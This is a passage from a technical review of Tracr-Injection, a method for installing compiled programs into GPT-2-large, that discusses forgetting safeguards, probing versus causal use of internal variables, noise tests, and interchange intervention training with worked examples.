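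For the two tasks with numbers, Vergara-Browne and Soto also had to change how GPT-2 splits text into tokens. GPT-2 often treats a number such as "123" as one token, while the compiled program works on separate digits. $\mathcal{L}_{ALG}$ compares the two residual streams position by position, so both models must split the input the same way. The researchers removed the multi-digit tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, so "123" becomes three tokens. Plain fine-tuning would not need this change to the pretrained model.

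### The training run

Each of the 80,000 training batches contained 12 task examples and 12 pieces of FineWeb text, each 70 tokens long. A full run therefore used about 67 million tokens of ordinary text. The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, was $10^{-6}$ for GPT-2 and $10^{-4}$ for the linear map. The map can change a hundred times faster because it starts untrained, while large steps could destroy abilities GPT-2 already has. A run took about 10 hours on a single A40, a data-centre GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. All experiments used the same settings and random seed.

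The plain fine-tuning baseline is trained the same way but without $\mathcal{L}_{ALG}$ or the swap, leaving only $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{KL}$. It learns the answers and stays close to the original model on web text, but can use any mechanism. Vergara-Browne and Soto expected it to score higher on the tasks, since nothing in its training competes with getting the answers right. They did not train a model with $\mathcal{L}_{ALG}$ but no swap, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two.

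### Task accuracy and retained abilities

Vergara-Browne and Soto used four measures to check for lost language ability. The first was perplexity on Tiny-Shakespeare, a small file of Shakespeare's plays. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, so lower is better. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, which is hard to guess without the whole passage. In SST-2, it classifies a film review as positive or negative, and in MRPC, it judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. For SST-2 and MRPC, the prompt included two solved examples, and the model's answer was whichever of the two options it scored higher.

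| Task | Model | Task accuracy | Perplexity | LAMBADA | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original GPT-2-large | 0.0–0.1% | 569.7 | 58.8% | 67.4% | 63.7% |
| Shuffle-Dyck | Plain fine-tuning | 100.0% | 569.3 | 58.8% | 65.1% | 58.8% |
| Shuffle-Dyck | Tracr-Injection | 99.9% | 569.9 | 58.8% | 75.2% | 66.7% |
| Counting | Plain fine-tuning | 99.8% | 571.2 | 58.7% | 71.0% | 61.8% |
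| Counting | Tracr-Injection | 99.2% | 571.4 | 58.8% | 64.0% | 65.7% |
| Addition | Plain fine-tuning | 99.7% | 570.1 | 58.7% | 67.2% | 66.2% |
| Addition | Tracr-Injection | 95.0% | 572.4 | 58.9% | 65.0% | 65.9% |

Tracr-Injection barely lowers accuracy on brackets and counting. It lowers accuracy more on addition, where the model gets 5.0% of sums wrong, against 0.3% for the baseline. The carrying program may be harder to imitate, or GPT-2 may rely on it but reproduce it imperfectly. Accuracy on familiar inputs can't distinguish between these explanations, so Vergara-Browne and Soto also decoded the program variables, added noise to the program subspace and tried inputs outside the training range.

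The best evidence that the model kept its language ability is that no LAMBADA score moved by more than 0.1 points. Perplexity rose by at most 0.5%, but its level, 570, is very high for GPT-2-large on English text, even Shakespeare's. A perplexity of 570 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 570 equally likely tokens. The paper does not explain the high value, and perplexity may not reveal moderate damage when it starts so high.

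SST-2 and MRPC are much noisier. SST-2 ranges from 64.0% to 75.2%, and the highest score belongs to the model that learned to match brackets with Tracr-Injection. Matching brackets has no obvious connection to judging film reviews, so the 7.8-point gain more likely came from training slightly shifting GPT-2's general preference between the words "positive" and "negative", which can flip many borderline reviews at once. On MRPC, about two thirds of the sentence pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "yes" would do about as well as any of these. The MRPC scores also match whole numbers of correct answers out of 408, the size of the standard validation set, and a sample that small gives a standard error of about 2.4 points.

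The paper reports no error bars and uses only one seed, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary between runs. The SST-2 and MRPC results are therefore not evidence that Tracr-Injection improves or harms these abilities, though they do rule out a complete collapse.

### Is a penalty on ordinary text enough to prevent forgetting?

When a network learns a new task, it often gets much worse at what it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The table above doesn't show how much $\mathcal{L}_{KL}$ helped prevent this, because every model was trained with that loss. The very low learning rate may have been enough on its own. Later work, mostly on other models, gives a better idea of what each choice contributes.

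The closest match is *Forgetting in Language Models*, in which Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a very small transformer on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition, one after another. With standard training, the model forgot earlier tasks when it learned each new one. When they also trained it on examples it had generated before starting each new task, it forgot nothing. In a more realistic test, they pretrained a model with 205 million weights on web text and then trained it on mathematical text. A KL penalty on web text led to the least forgetting, and ordinary next-word training on the same text did nearly as well.

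The difference was larger when Marek and colleagues did not have the model's original training data, as is the case with GPT-2, whose training text OpenAI never released. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and used another model's pretraining text as a substitute. The KL penalty almost completely prevented forgetting. Next-word training on the substitute text caused more forgetting than no protection, perhaps because the model had to learn an unfamiliar collection of text as well as the new task. The penalty only trains the model to keep its old predictions, so the source of the text does not matter much. This supports Vergara-Browne and Soto's use of a KL loss with FineWeb.

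Marek and colleagues also found that a low learning rate reduces forgetting on its own but needs proportionally more training steps. Even a strong penalty, they found, fails when a model has no spare capacity. One of their models, which had only 6 million weights and had already been trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. GPT-2-large is far larger, and three narrow tasks probably don't come close to using up its capacity.

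A small amount of text may be enough. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, trained GPT-2-style models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text, and mixed in some of the original pretraining data. A share of 1% was enough to prevent most forgetting. They fitted the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning with

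$$\mathcal{L}_{pt} = \mathcal{L}^0_{pt} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1 + Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E,$$

where $\mathcal{L}^0_{pt}$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the amount of new training text, and $p$ the share of old text in the mix. The other letters are constants fitted for each kind of text. In this formula, mixing in old text has the same effect as enlarging the model by a factor of $1 + Bp$. For a set of generated mathematics questions, the kind of text most like Tracr-Injection's tasks, they found $B = 9{,}135$. With $p = 0.01$, the factor is about 92. Half of the examples in Tracr-Injection's batches are ordinary text, which is generous by this standard, although Bethune and colleagues used next-word training and had the original data.

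Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested a KL penalty and mixed-in web text both separately and together. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on 1,000 examples of a task, using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices. Each result averages seven random seeds, five tasks and four model sizes:

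| Protection | Points lost on general benchmarks | Points gained on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| One web text per task example | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Both | −0.1 | 1.5 |

The penalty prevents more forgetting than the mixed-in text does, but the model also learns less of the new task. Combining a weaker penalty of 0.001 with web text kept the full gain and lost 2.8 points. Tracr-Injection may face a similar trade-off, and part of its 5% error rate on addition could come from $\mathcal{L}_{KL}$. But the baseline is trained with the same loss and reaches 99.7% accuracy, so the penalty alone cannot explain the errors.

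Riemer and colleagues computed their penalty on the task examples, whereas Tracr-Injection computes it on ordinary text. Their penalty worked well, but one also computed on task data failed in *Towards Continual Learning*. There, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Qwen3-8B on financial questions, with a KL penalty on the model's answers to those questions. The original model averaged 78.0 on five general benchmarks. After training without a penalty it scored 23.6, and with penalties of increasing strength it scored 23.2, 21.3 and 10.6. The two studies differ in several ways, including the use of LoRA and the length of the answers, and neither isolates the cause. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) points out that a penalty computed only on task data does not constrain the model on any other prompt. $\mathcal{L}_{KL}$ avoids this problem, at least for text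 that resembles FineWeb.

Chavan and colleagues had more success by restricting the weights rather than the outputs. They blocked changes to the top 99% of the directions in which each weight matrix acts most strongly. After training on the financial questions, the model scored 82.3 on the general benchmarks, compared with 81.0 before training and 23.7 after unrestricted training. They did not combine this method with a loss on internal states, so it is unclear whether changing only the remaining directions is enough to install a program.

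A large change in a model's predictions on the new task is also a warning sign of forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and found that forgetting depended mainly on the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. A simple curve relating the two explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. By this measure Tracr-Injection should be risky, because GPT-2 began with almost no correct answers and had to change its predictions a lot. GPT-2's stable LAMBADA score suggests that a model can change a lot on a narrow task if something limits how much it changes elsewhere. However, LAMBADA is only one benchmark, and the small learning rate could also explain the stable score.

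It is unclear whether larger models are easier to protect. Bethune and colleagues found that smaller models forget more, and Marek and colleagues found the same when comparing models with equal pretraining loss. Riemer and colleagues found the opposite, with the drop in unprotected models growing from 9.3 points in the smallest to 20.9 in the largest. Chavan and colleagues found that unprotected Qwen3 models lost 30 to 38 points at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Results from GPT-2 therefore don't show how much protection a current model would need.

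*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes nearly the same recipe as Tracr-Injection, training language models on a small synthetic dataset with a KL penalty on 100 sentences from Wikipedia and books at every update. Each of its experiments with BERT uses 40 fine-tuned copies that differ only in the random starting vector for an invented word. Similar repeated runs of Tracr-Injection would show how much of the variation in its SST-2 scores is noise.

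More runs would not reveal damage to abilities that the benchmarks leave out. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* found that general methods against forgetting did not preserve the ability to follow instructions specific to translation. Damage is most likely in abilities close to what the model learned, but Vergara-Browne and Soto's four measures are all far from the injected tasks. GPT-2 might have become worse at reading dates and prices after losing its multi-digit tokens, or at closing brackets in code, without any change in its LAMBADA score. Their FineWeb passages are also too short to test how it handles long documents.

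## Are the program's variables only stored in the model, or does it use them?

During distillation, the algorithm loss trains GPT-2 to store the program's variables in its residual stream, and the swap trains its later layers to rely on the directions that store them. Vergara-Browne and Soto tested both on the bracket task by decoding the variables from the trained model and then adding noise to the directions that carry the result.

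### Decoding the bracket counts

The decoder reuses the linear map $W$ from training, which translates GPT-2's vector at one token into the compiled model's one-hot blocks. The decoded value of a variable is the one with the largest entry in its block. For a variable $v$ with possible values $A_v$, and GPT-2's vector $h_t$ at token $t$, that is

$$\hat v_t = \arg\max_{a \in A_v}\,(W h_t)_{v,a}.$$

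Vergara-Browne and Soto give the full result for the prompt "Are parentheses here correctly matched? [(]). Answer:", with 30 variables at 15 tokens. These are some of the values:

| Variable | ? | [ | ( | ] | ) | Answer | : |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "[" opened | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "]" closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square difference | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round difference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
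| Any difference nonzero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced so far | true | false | false | false | true | true | true |
| Final result | false | false | false | false | false | false | true |
| Position | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 16 |

The counts and differences are all correct, and the final result becomes true only at the colon, where the model has to answer. The only visible error is the last token's position, which comes out as 16 instead of 14. This error is harmless because the bracket program never uses positions, but the cosine loss would have penalized a mistake in an important variable just as lightly.

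The paper reports no decoding accuracy over a test set, and one prompt isn't enough to judge how reliable the decoding is. This prompt is also easy, because 18 of the 30 variables have the same value at all 15 tokens. Nine of these are the raw attention outputs from counting. Each is a single number, so its block has only one entry, and picking the largest entry gives the same label whatever GPT-2 has stored. The curly-bracket variables and the negative counters stay at 0 throughout. A string like ")(" would test the negative counters.

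It is also unsurprising that the counts can be found in GPT-2, because training rewarded GPT-2 for holding them. Researchers normally fit a probe to a finished network, so a successful probe shows something the network learned for other reasons. Here, training updated GPT-2 and the map together, and the loss fell whenever the map's output moved closer to the compiled model's states. The paper also doesn't compare this map with one fitted to the plain fine-tuning baseline, which may hold some of the same counts.

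Picking the largest entry is a lenient test, too. Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, the opening brackets $o$ and the closing brackets $c$ so far, and the network never subtracted one from the other. A map could still give each candidate difference $d$ the score

$$2d\,(o-c) - d^2,$$

which is linear in $o$ and $c$ apart from a constant, and is always highest at $d = o - c$. With three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the candidates 0, 1, 2 and 3 score 0, 3, 4 and 3, so the decoder reports a difference of 2. The decoder has done the subtraction, not the network. The algorithm loss demands more than this, since it compares the map's whole output with the compiled vector. But a correct table of decoded values doesn't show that GPT-2 met the stricter demand.

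### Why readable information can go unused

*Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a network's internal states depend entirely on its input, so they can't hold information that the input lacks. A successful probe shows only that the network has put some of that information into an easily readable form. Later layers may ignore it, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing.

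*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) reports used and unused copies of the same variable within one prompt. Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, had to complete sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The answer depends on the country, which the model never writes. At the last token of the prompt, a simple readout identified the country 92–100% of the time from layer 12 onward. Yet replacing the model's entire state at that token with the state from a prompt about another country had no effect at any layer tested up to layer 20.

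Shalev Merin replaced only the 24 dimensions that encode the country at the city's own token, and the answer changed to the other country's capital in 79% of 1,038 pairs. Editing a few dimensions can mislead by activating directions that are normally inactive, but replacing the whole state at that token had a similar effect, in 85% of pairs. A probe alone could not have shown which copy of the country the model used.

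Probes can also detect traces of the input. In another experiment, Shalev Merin compared prompts that were identical except for one token. In one model, the difference was detectable at the last token even when the changed token was a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. A probe that compared such prompts identified the word 99–100% of the time. A probe that seems to find a computed value may therefore be reconstructing it from the inputs, like the decoder that does its own subtraction.

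A network can also use information that a probe reads poorly, so GPT-2 could depend on a quantity in a form that the linear map misses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image transformer to count objects in simple pictures, then probed the network's state for a single object to recover the total count. The probe did poorly in the middle layers, yet inserting one object's state from a picture with two objects into a picture with one changed the network's answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, the same kind of probe was over 90% accurate, but replacing the state did not change the answer.

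Failed interventions also need careful interpretation. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that deleting the single direction a probe reads does not delete the information. Erasing the whole subspace did stop every linear probe in the study from reading it, and the models turned out to depend on it. This is a reason to be cautious about Dai and Fan's finding that overwriting a readable count at the final token left the answer unchanged. But they also replaced the full state at that token with the state from a prompt with a different count. At the last layer, this made every model give the other prompt's answer in 20 of 20 trials. The models still gave that answer when Dai and Fan set the readable count back to its original value. The count's direction made up only 3–9% of the difference between the two states, so something else in the state carried the answer.

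### Can a model bypass states it was trained to match?

A more specific risk for Tracr-Injection is that GPT-2 learns to match the compiled states but doesn't rely on them to produce its answers. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, observed this in a model that answers questions about pictures. Before it answers, the model produces a series of internal vectors, which an added loss trains to match an encoding of the relevant part of the picture. The researchers trained five versions of the model, then set the vectors to zero, added noise to them or swapped in another example's vectors. None of these changes moved accuracy by more than about four points on their main benchmark, so the models were mostly producing their answers without using the vectors, which the loss on answers allows.

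Across the five versions, those with a closer cosine match tended to have lower accuracy (correlation −0.94). This correlation is mostly due to two versions, which had the highest cosines and scored 57.1%, while the other three scored about 70%. Among those three, accuracy rose slightly with cosine. The intervention results are better evidence because they hold for all five versions.

The swap in Tracr-Injection is meant to block this kind of bypass, but only intervening on the trained model can show whether the swap worked.

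### The noise test

Vergara-Browne and Soto added noise to the residual stream after the last layer that the algorithm loss covers. At every strength they tried, noise in the directions that encode the program's final variables did more damage than noise in the same number of random directions. They ran the test only on Shuffle-Dyck and describe the result as partial evidence that the model uses these directions.

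This supports the claim that GPT-2 uses the stored answer, but random directions are a weak comparison. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) disturbed the activations of the smallest GPT-2 model on about 2 million tokens of text. Uniformly random directions changed its predictions less than directions that followed the spread of its real activations. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, so a uniformly random direction mostly points where they vary little. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that six newer models were more sensitive to directions that represent a concept, such as gender or wealth, than to mixtures of two such directions. Random directions showed no such difference from their mixtures. Disturbing almost any meaningful direction might therefore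 do more damage than disturbing a random one.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows that doing better than a random control can be weak evidence that a model uses what a probe reads. The study took a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B and split its direction into features, which are simpler components found by a separate network. Some features mattered both to the probe and, by a measure of sensitivity, to the model's answer. Removing those flipped 10.5% of the model's true-or-false answers, averaged over five runs, and up to 27% with a larger set. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 5.9%, and removing random features flipped 1.0%. The features that mattered mainly to the probe therefore had about six times the effect of random ones, even though the model was much more sensitive to other features.

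Random noise also changes any few directions too little to reveal a competing shortcut. Suppose the final result takes up two of GPT-2-large's 1,280 dimensions. On average, only 2/1,280 of the noise's squared length, or about 0.16%, falls in those two. The same small share falls in any other two directions, including two that might hold a shortcut's guess. If GPT-2 combined the program's result with such a guess, the noise test could have the same outcome. A more informative control would repeat the training swap on test questions and measure how often the answer stays the same.

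### Was the stored answer computed by the program?

Even with a better control, adding noise at this layer could show only that the later layers read the stored answer, not how the earlier layers computed it.

Neither the algorithm loss nor the swap forces GPT-2 to compute one variable from another. If GPT-2 computed the result from the brackets by some other method and stored the counts without using them, the decoded table would look the same as for a network that runs the program. Noise on the stored result would also do damage in both cases.

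Testing whether the model uses an intermediate variable or only stores it requires changing the variable and observing the effect. On "[(])", for example, the square-bracket difference is 0 when the model answers. If a researcher set it to 1 before the layer that computes the flags, a network running the program would treat the string as unbalanced and answer "no", while a network that only stores the counts would still answer "yes". Vergara-Browne and Soto report no such test.

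*Same Function, Different Mechanism* gives direct evidence that the location of an intervention matters. For each of its two compiled programs that detect "ab", it removed the pair of directions the compiler had assigned to a step and recorded how the output changed. It then tested how well other pairs could account for that change on strings not used in the fit. At four intermediate steps, the correct pair had almost no error, while pairs belonging to other named variables had relative errors of at least 0.67. The best of 500 random pairs came fairly close, with errors of 0.009 to 0.058, so even at these steps the test depends on which candidate pairs are compared. At the final output, all 500 random pairs did as well as the correct one. The noise test on GPT-2 intervenes where the program's result is already complete, so it is unlikely to distinguish one method of computing that result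 from another.

Some of the program's variables are hard to compute without the earlier ones. For instance, a network that gets the negative counter right on new strings probably tracks something like the running difference, so it plausibly computes the counter the way the program does. But this doesn't show that GPT-2 gets the difference from the directions where the map finds it, or that its answer depends on the counter.

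### When supervising a hidden quantity changes what a network learns

A loss on an internal quantity can still have a large effect on the method a network learns. The clearest case comes from Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, who trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. Long multiplication is harder to learn than addition because a digit in the middle of the product depends on many pairs of digits. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and write $a_i$ and $b_j$ for the digits of the two factors and $r_k$ for the carry out of column $k$, with $r_{-1} = 0$. Then

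$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat c_k / 10 \rfloor.$$

The running sum $\hat c_k$ determines both the answer's digit $c_k$ and the next carry. For 27 × 46, the units column gives 7 × 6 = 42, so the network writes 2 and carries 4. The tens column gives 2 × 6 + 7 × 4 + 4 = 44, so it writes 4 and carries 4. The hundreds column gives 2 × 4 + 4 = 12, so it writes 2, and the carry of 1 becomes the first digit of the answer, 1,242.

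Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer from scratch on 80,800 examples. When trained on the answers alone, it got about 1% of products right, although about 81% of individual digits were correct. Training for 60 passes through the data didn't help, and neither did a model with 12 layers and eight heads per layer. The two-layer model learned the leftmost digit and the first few digits from the right, but never the middle ones.

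They then attached a linear readout to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to predict the running sum. If $z_k^h$ is the prediction from head $h$ at the position of digit $k$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{LM} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\big(z_k^h - \hat c_k\big)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ is the ordinary loss on the next token and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term. The same two-layer network now reached 99% accuracy. Such a jump means that the added loss changed how the network computes its answers. If it had only added an unused copy of the running sum, accuracy would have stayed near 1%.

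But the loss did not fully determine how the network multiplied. Bai and colleagues compared this network with one that first learned to multiply with written intermediate steps, which they gradually removed. The second network reached 100% accuracy. In both networks, first-layer heads picked out the pairs of digits to multiply, and second-layer heads collected the results. But the network trained on running sums also had a head that attended to all the relevant digits at once.

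They inspected the model's attention patterns but did not overwrite the running sum to see whether the answer changed to match. The loss may have helped mainly by teaching the attention heads which digits to gather. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar for their picture model, where the added loss seems to have changed the answers through shared weights rather than through the vectors it supervised.

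In the multiplication study, the model failed without supervision and succeeded with it, so its accuracy was evidence that it had learned a new method. Accuracy provides no such evidence for Tracr-Injection, because plain fine-tuning already solves its three tasks almost perfectly. Training on swapped internal states directly targets the connections between variables. An experiment on handwritten digits compares this approach with training a network only to predict the variables.

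## Can training on swapped internal states tie the network to the program?

An interchange intervention, or swap for short, gives part of a network the state it had on a different input. The input that supplies the state is called the source, and the one that the network is answering is called the base. For a model $M$, base $b$, source $s$ and internal part $V$,

$$\mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V) = \text{the output of } M \text{ on } b \text{ when } V \text{ has the value it takes on } s.$$

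The same definition works for a program, whose internal parts are its variables. If the base is 36 + 59 and the source is 32 + 51, which has no carry, the column procedure gives 85 after the source's carry replaces the base's. That differs from both the base's answer, 95, and the source's, 83, so a network that also outputs 85 after the same swap is unlikely to have done so by accident.

To make the same swap in a network, the researcher needs an alignment $\Pi$, which specifies the part of the network $\Pi(V)$ that should hold each program variable $V$. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, use these terms to define when a network follows a program. The program $C$ is a causal abstraction of the network $N$ if, for each variable $V$ and all inputs $b$ and $s$,

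$$\mathrm{IntInv}(C, b, s, V) = \kappa\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\big),$$

where $\kappa$ turns the network's scores into an answer, usually by picking the highest. Few networks meet this standard exactly, so researchers report how often the two sides agree. With $n$ possible inputs, the interchange intervention accuracy for a variable is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbb{1}\Big[\mathrm{IntInv}(C, b, s, V) = \kappa\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)\Big].$$

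The number of pairs is usually far too large to try them all, and researchers test a random sample.

### Right answers, wrong swaps

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a network so small that every swap can be worked out by hand. It computes "and": given two inputs that are each true (1) or false (0), it should answer true only if both are. Two hidden values feed into one score:

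$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2, \qquad \text{score} = h_1 + h_2 - 1.$$

The network answers true if the score is above 0. The scores for TT, TF, FT and FF are 0.05, −0.5, −0.45 and −1, so all four answers are right. The program has two variables, $V_1$ for the first input and $V_2$ for the second, which the alignment assigns to $h_1$ and $h_2$. Probing would not reveal a problem, because $h_1$ is at least 0.45 when the first input is true and at most 0.05 when it is false, and $h_2$ separates the second input equally well.

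There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables, which makes 32 swaps. The network gets these six wrong:

| Swapped variable | Base | Source | Program's answer | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V_1$ | TT | TF | true | 0.00 |
| $V_1$ | FT | TT | true | 0.00 |
| $V_1$ | FT | TF | true | −0.05 |
| $V_2$ | TT | FT | true | 0.00 |
| $V_2$ | TF | TT | true | 0.00 |
| $V_2$ | TF | FT | true | −0.05 |

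In the third row, for example, the program takes "true" for the first input from TF and "true" for the second from FT, so it answers true. The network adds 0.45 and 0.5, which falls short of 1. On TT it reaches 1.05, and so answers correctly, only because each hidden value also contains 0.05 from the other input. A swap can remove those contributions.

The network's interchange intervention accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%, but a network that always answered false would score 75%, because the program answers true after only 8 of the 32 swaps. This network gets only two of those eight right, and both swap TT with itself, which changes nothing. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we also know how many of the swaps should have changed the answer.

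### Training on the swaps

Interchange intervention training (IIT) turns the test into a loss. During training, the researcher makes a swap in the network, makes the matching swap in the program, and uses the program's output as the correct answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{IIT} = \sum_{b,\,s}\mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(C, b, s, V),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(N_\theta, b, s, \Pi(V))\Big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Gradients flow back through the swap into both runs. The weights before the swap therefore learn from the source run how to write the variable, and the weights after it learn how to use the variable.

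One update is enough to repair the "and" network. The published weights match a step on the swap that combines $h_1 = 0.45$ from TF with $h_2 = 0.5$ from FT, a combination that no single input produces. The score is −0.05 and the target is true, so the step raises the weights involved:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weights into $h_1$ | 0.45, 0.05 | 0.5012, 0.05 |
| Weights into $h_2$ | 0.05, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.5512 |
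| Output weights | 1, 1 | 1.0231, 1.0256 |
| Bias | −1 | −0.9488 |

The same combination now scores $1.0231 \times 0.5012 + 1.0256 \times 0.5512 - 0.9488 \approx 0.13$, and the network agrees with the program on all 32 swaps. The leaks of 0.05 are still there, but no answer depends on them.

If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. This follows because no term in the sum can be negative, so each must be zero, and a zero term means that the two outputs agree. *CAuSE* (2025), which uses IIT to explain the decisions of classifiers that take both images and text, describes the method as guaranteeing that swaps in the two models have analogous effects. That guarantee holds only at zero loss, which training on sampled pairs rarely reaches, and it covers only the variables in the alignment.

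### Do the swaps help on new combinations of digits?

The largest gain that Geiger and colleagues report comes from a puzzle with four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer: the top-right digit if it is 0 to 3, the bottom-left if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right if it is 7 to 9. The training grids leave out some digits in each corner. For example, a 2 never appears at the top right but does appear elsewhere. The test measures how well a network handles the missing combinations of digit and position.

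The network was ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network. The program's variables were the four digits, and the alignment assigned each to the matching quarter of an early layer. Geiger and colleagues compared IIT with two other ways of using the same program. In one, they trained the network so that a linear classifier could read each digit from its quarter of the layer, which closely resembles the algorithm loss in Tracr-Injection. In the other, data augmentation, they cut and pasted quarters of the input images and used the program to label the new grids.

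| Training method | Answers, training grids | Answers, test grids | Swaps, training grids | Swaps, test grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.10% | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Predicting the variables | 99.64% | 0.00% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| Data augmentation | 99.40% | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| IIT | 99.60% | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| IIT and predicting the variables | 99.60% | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |
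| IIT without moves between corners | 99.41% | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |

Guessing would score about 10%, so a score of zero suggests that the network had learned which digits each corner could supply and never gave any others. Making the digits readable did not change that.

In the full IIT method, a swap can also move a digit's internal state from one corner to another, for instance from the bottom left of the source to the top right of the base. Without those moves, test accuracy falls to 0.09%, as the last row of the table shows. An ordinary swap, which keeps the state in the same corner, can never put a 2 at the top right, because no training grid has one there to copy. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from showing the later layers the missing combinations. Data augmentation does this with the images and works almost as well, so the comparison is only weak evidence that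 ordinary swaps teach a network to generalise.

The same row also shows that high interchange accuracy on training inputs may not carry over to new ones. That network agreed with the program on 99.47% of swaps between training grids but only 16.88% of swaps between test grids, so it came close to causal abstraction only on the training grids.

In a second experiment, on ReaSCAN, a network reads a command and moves an agent around a grid. IIT and a loss for predicting the variables seem to complement each other on this task. Averaged over three runs, IIT raised accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of size and shape from 41.7% to 65.7%, and adding the prediction loss raised it to 74.8%. When the target lay in a direction left out of training, IIT alone reached 0.3% and the combination reached 14.7%. On unfamiliar colours, the prediction loss did slightly better than IIT, with 76.9% against 74.1%.

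### A pretrained language model with one aligned variable

Geiger and colleagues also trained BERT, a pretrained language model with 12 layers, which makes this the closest of their experiments to installing a program in GPT-2. The MQNLI task is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread".

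The program first works out how the two verb phrases are related, then uses this relation to compare the full sentences. For example, "eating stale bread happily" entails "eating bread". The relation is the only variable in the alignment, and it is matched to BERT's vector for the first sentence's verb. Geiger and colleagues drew 20 sources for each of 50,000 base examples and tried to make sure that swaps from 10 of them would change the answer. This avoids filling the training data with uninformative swaps.

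With the variable at layer 6 or later, IIT brought both answer accuracy and interchange accuracy to nearly 100%. Placing it in the first few layers gave lower accuracy, perhaps because BERT had not yet combined the words it needed. Data augmentation also produced perfect answers, but very low interchange accuracy. BERT can therefore learn to answer perfectly without storing the relation where the alignment places it.

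Despite its low score, the augmented BERT may still compute the relation at another token or spread the result over several, since nothing in its training favoured the verb's position. IIT does better on this measure partly because it trains the network at the position being tested. IIT is still useful for installing a program, because the person installing it can choose the position in advance. But the experiment covers only one variable and doesn't measure whether BERT kept its other language abilities.

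### What the rest of the network is doing

IIT swaps internal states only in the parts of the network that are in the alignment. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, point out that the remaining parts can still affect the answer. Their example is a network with three nodes that should compute $3x + 2$, with only one node in the alignment. Suppose the aligned node holds $3x + 2$, the other two hold $x$ and $-x$, and the network adds all three. The sum is always right because the extra nodes cancel out. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, swapping the aligned node makes the network output 14, which matches the program. But swapping only the node that holds $x$ changes the output from 5 to 8, although that node has no role in the program.

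This example is harmless until someone edits the network or tries to find its mechanism. In a larger network, the unaligned parts may hold some of the program's computation, or a shortcut that usually agrees with it. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a strictness loss, which penalises any change in the output when a swap affects only an unaligned part $U$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{strict} = \sum_{b,\,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(N_\theta, b, s, U)\big),$$

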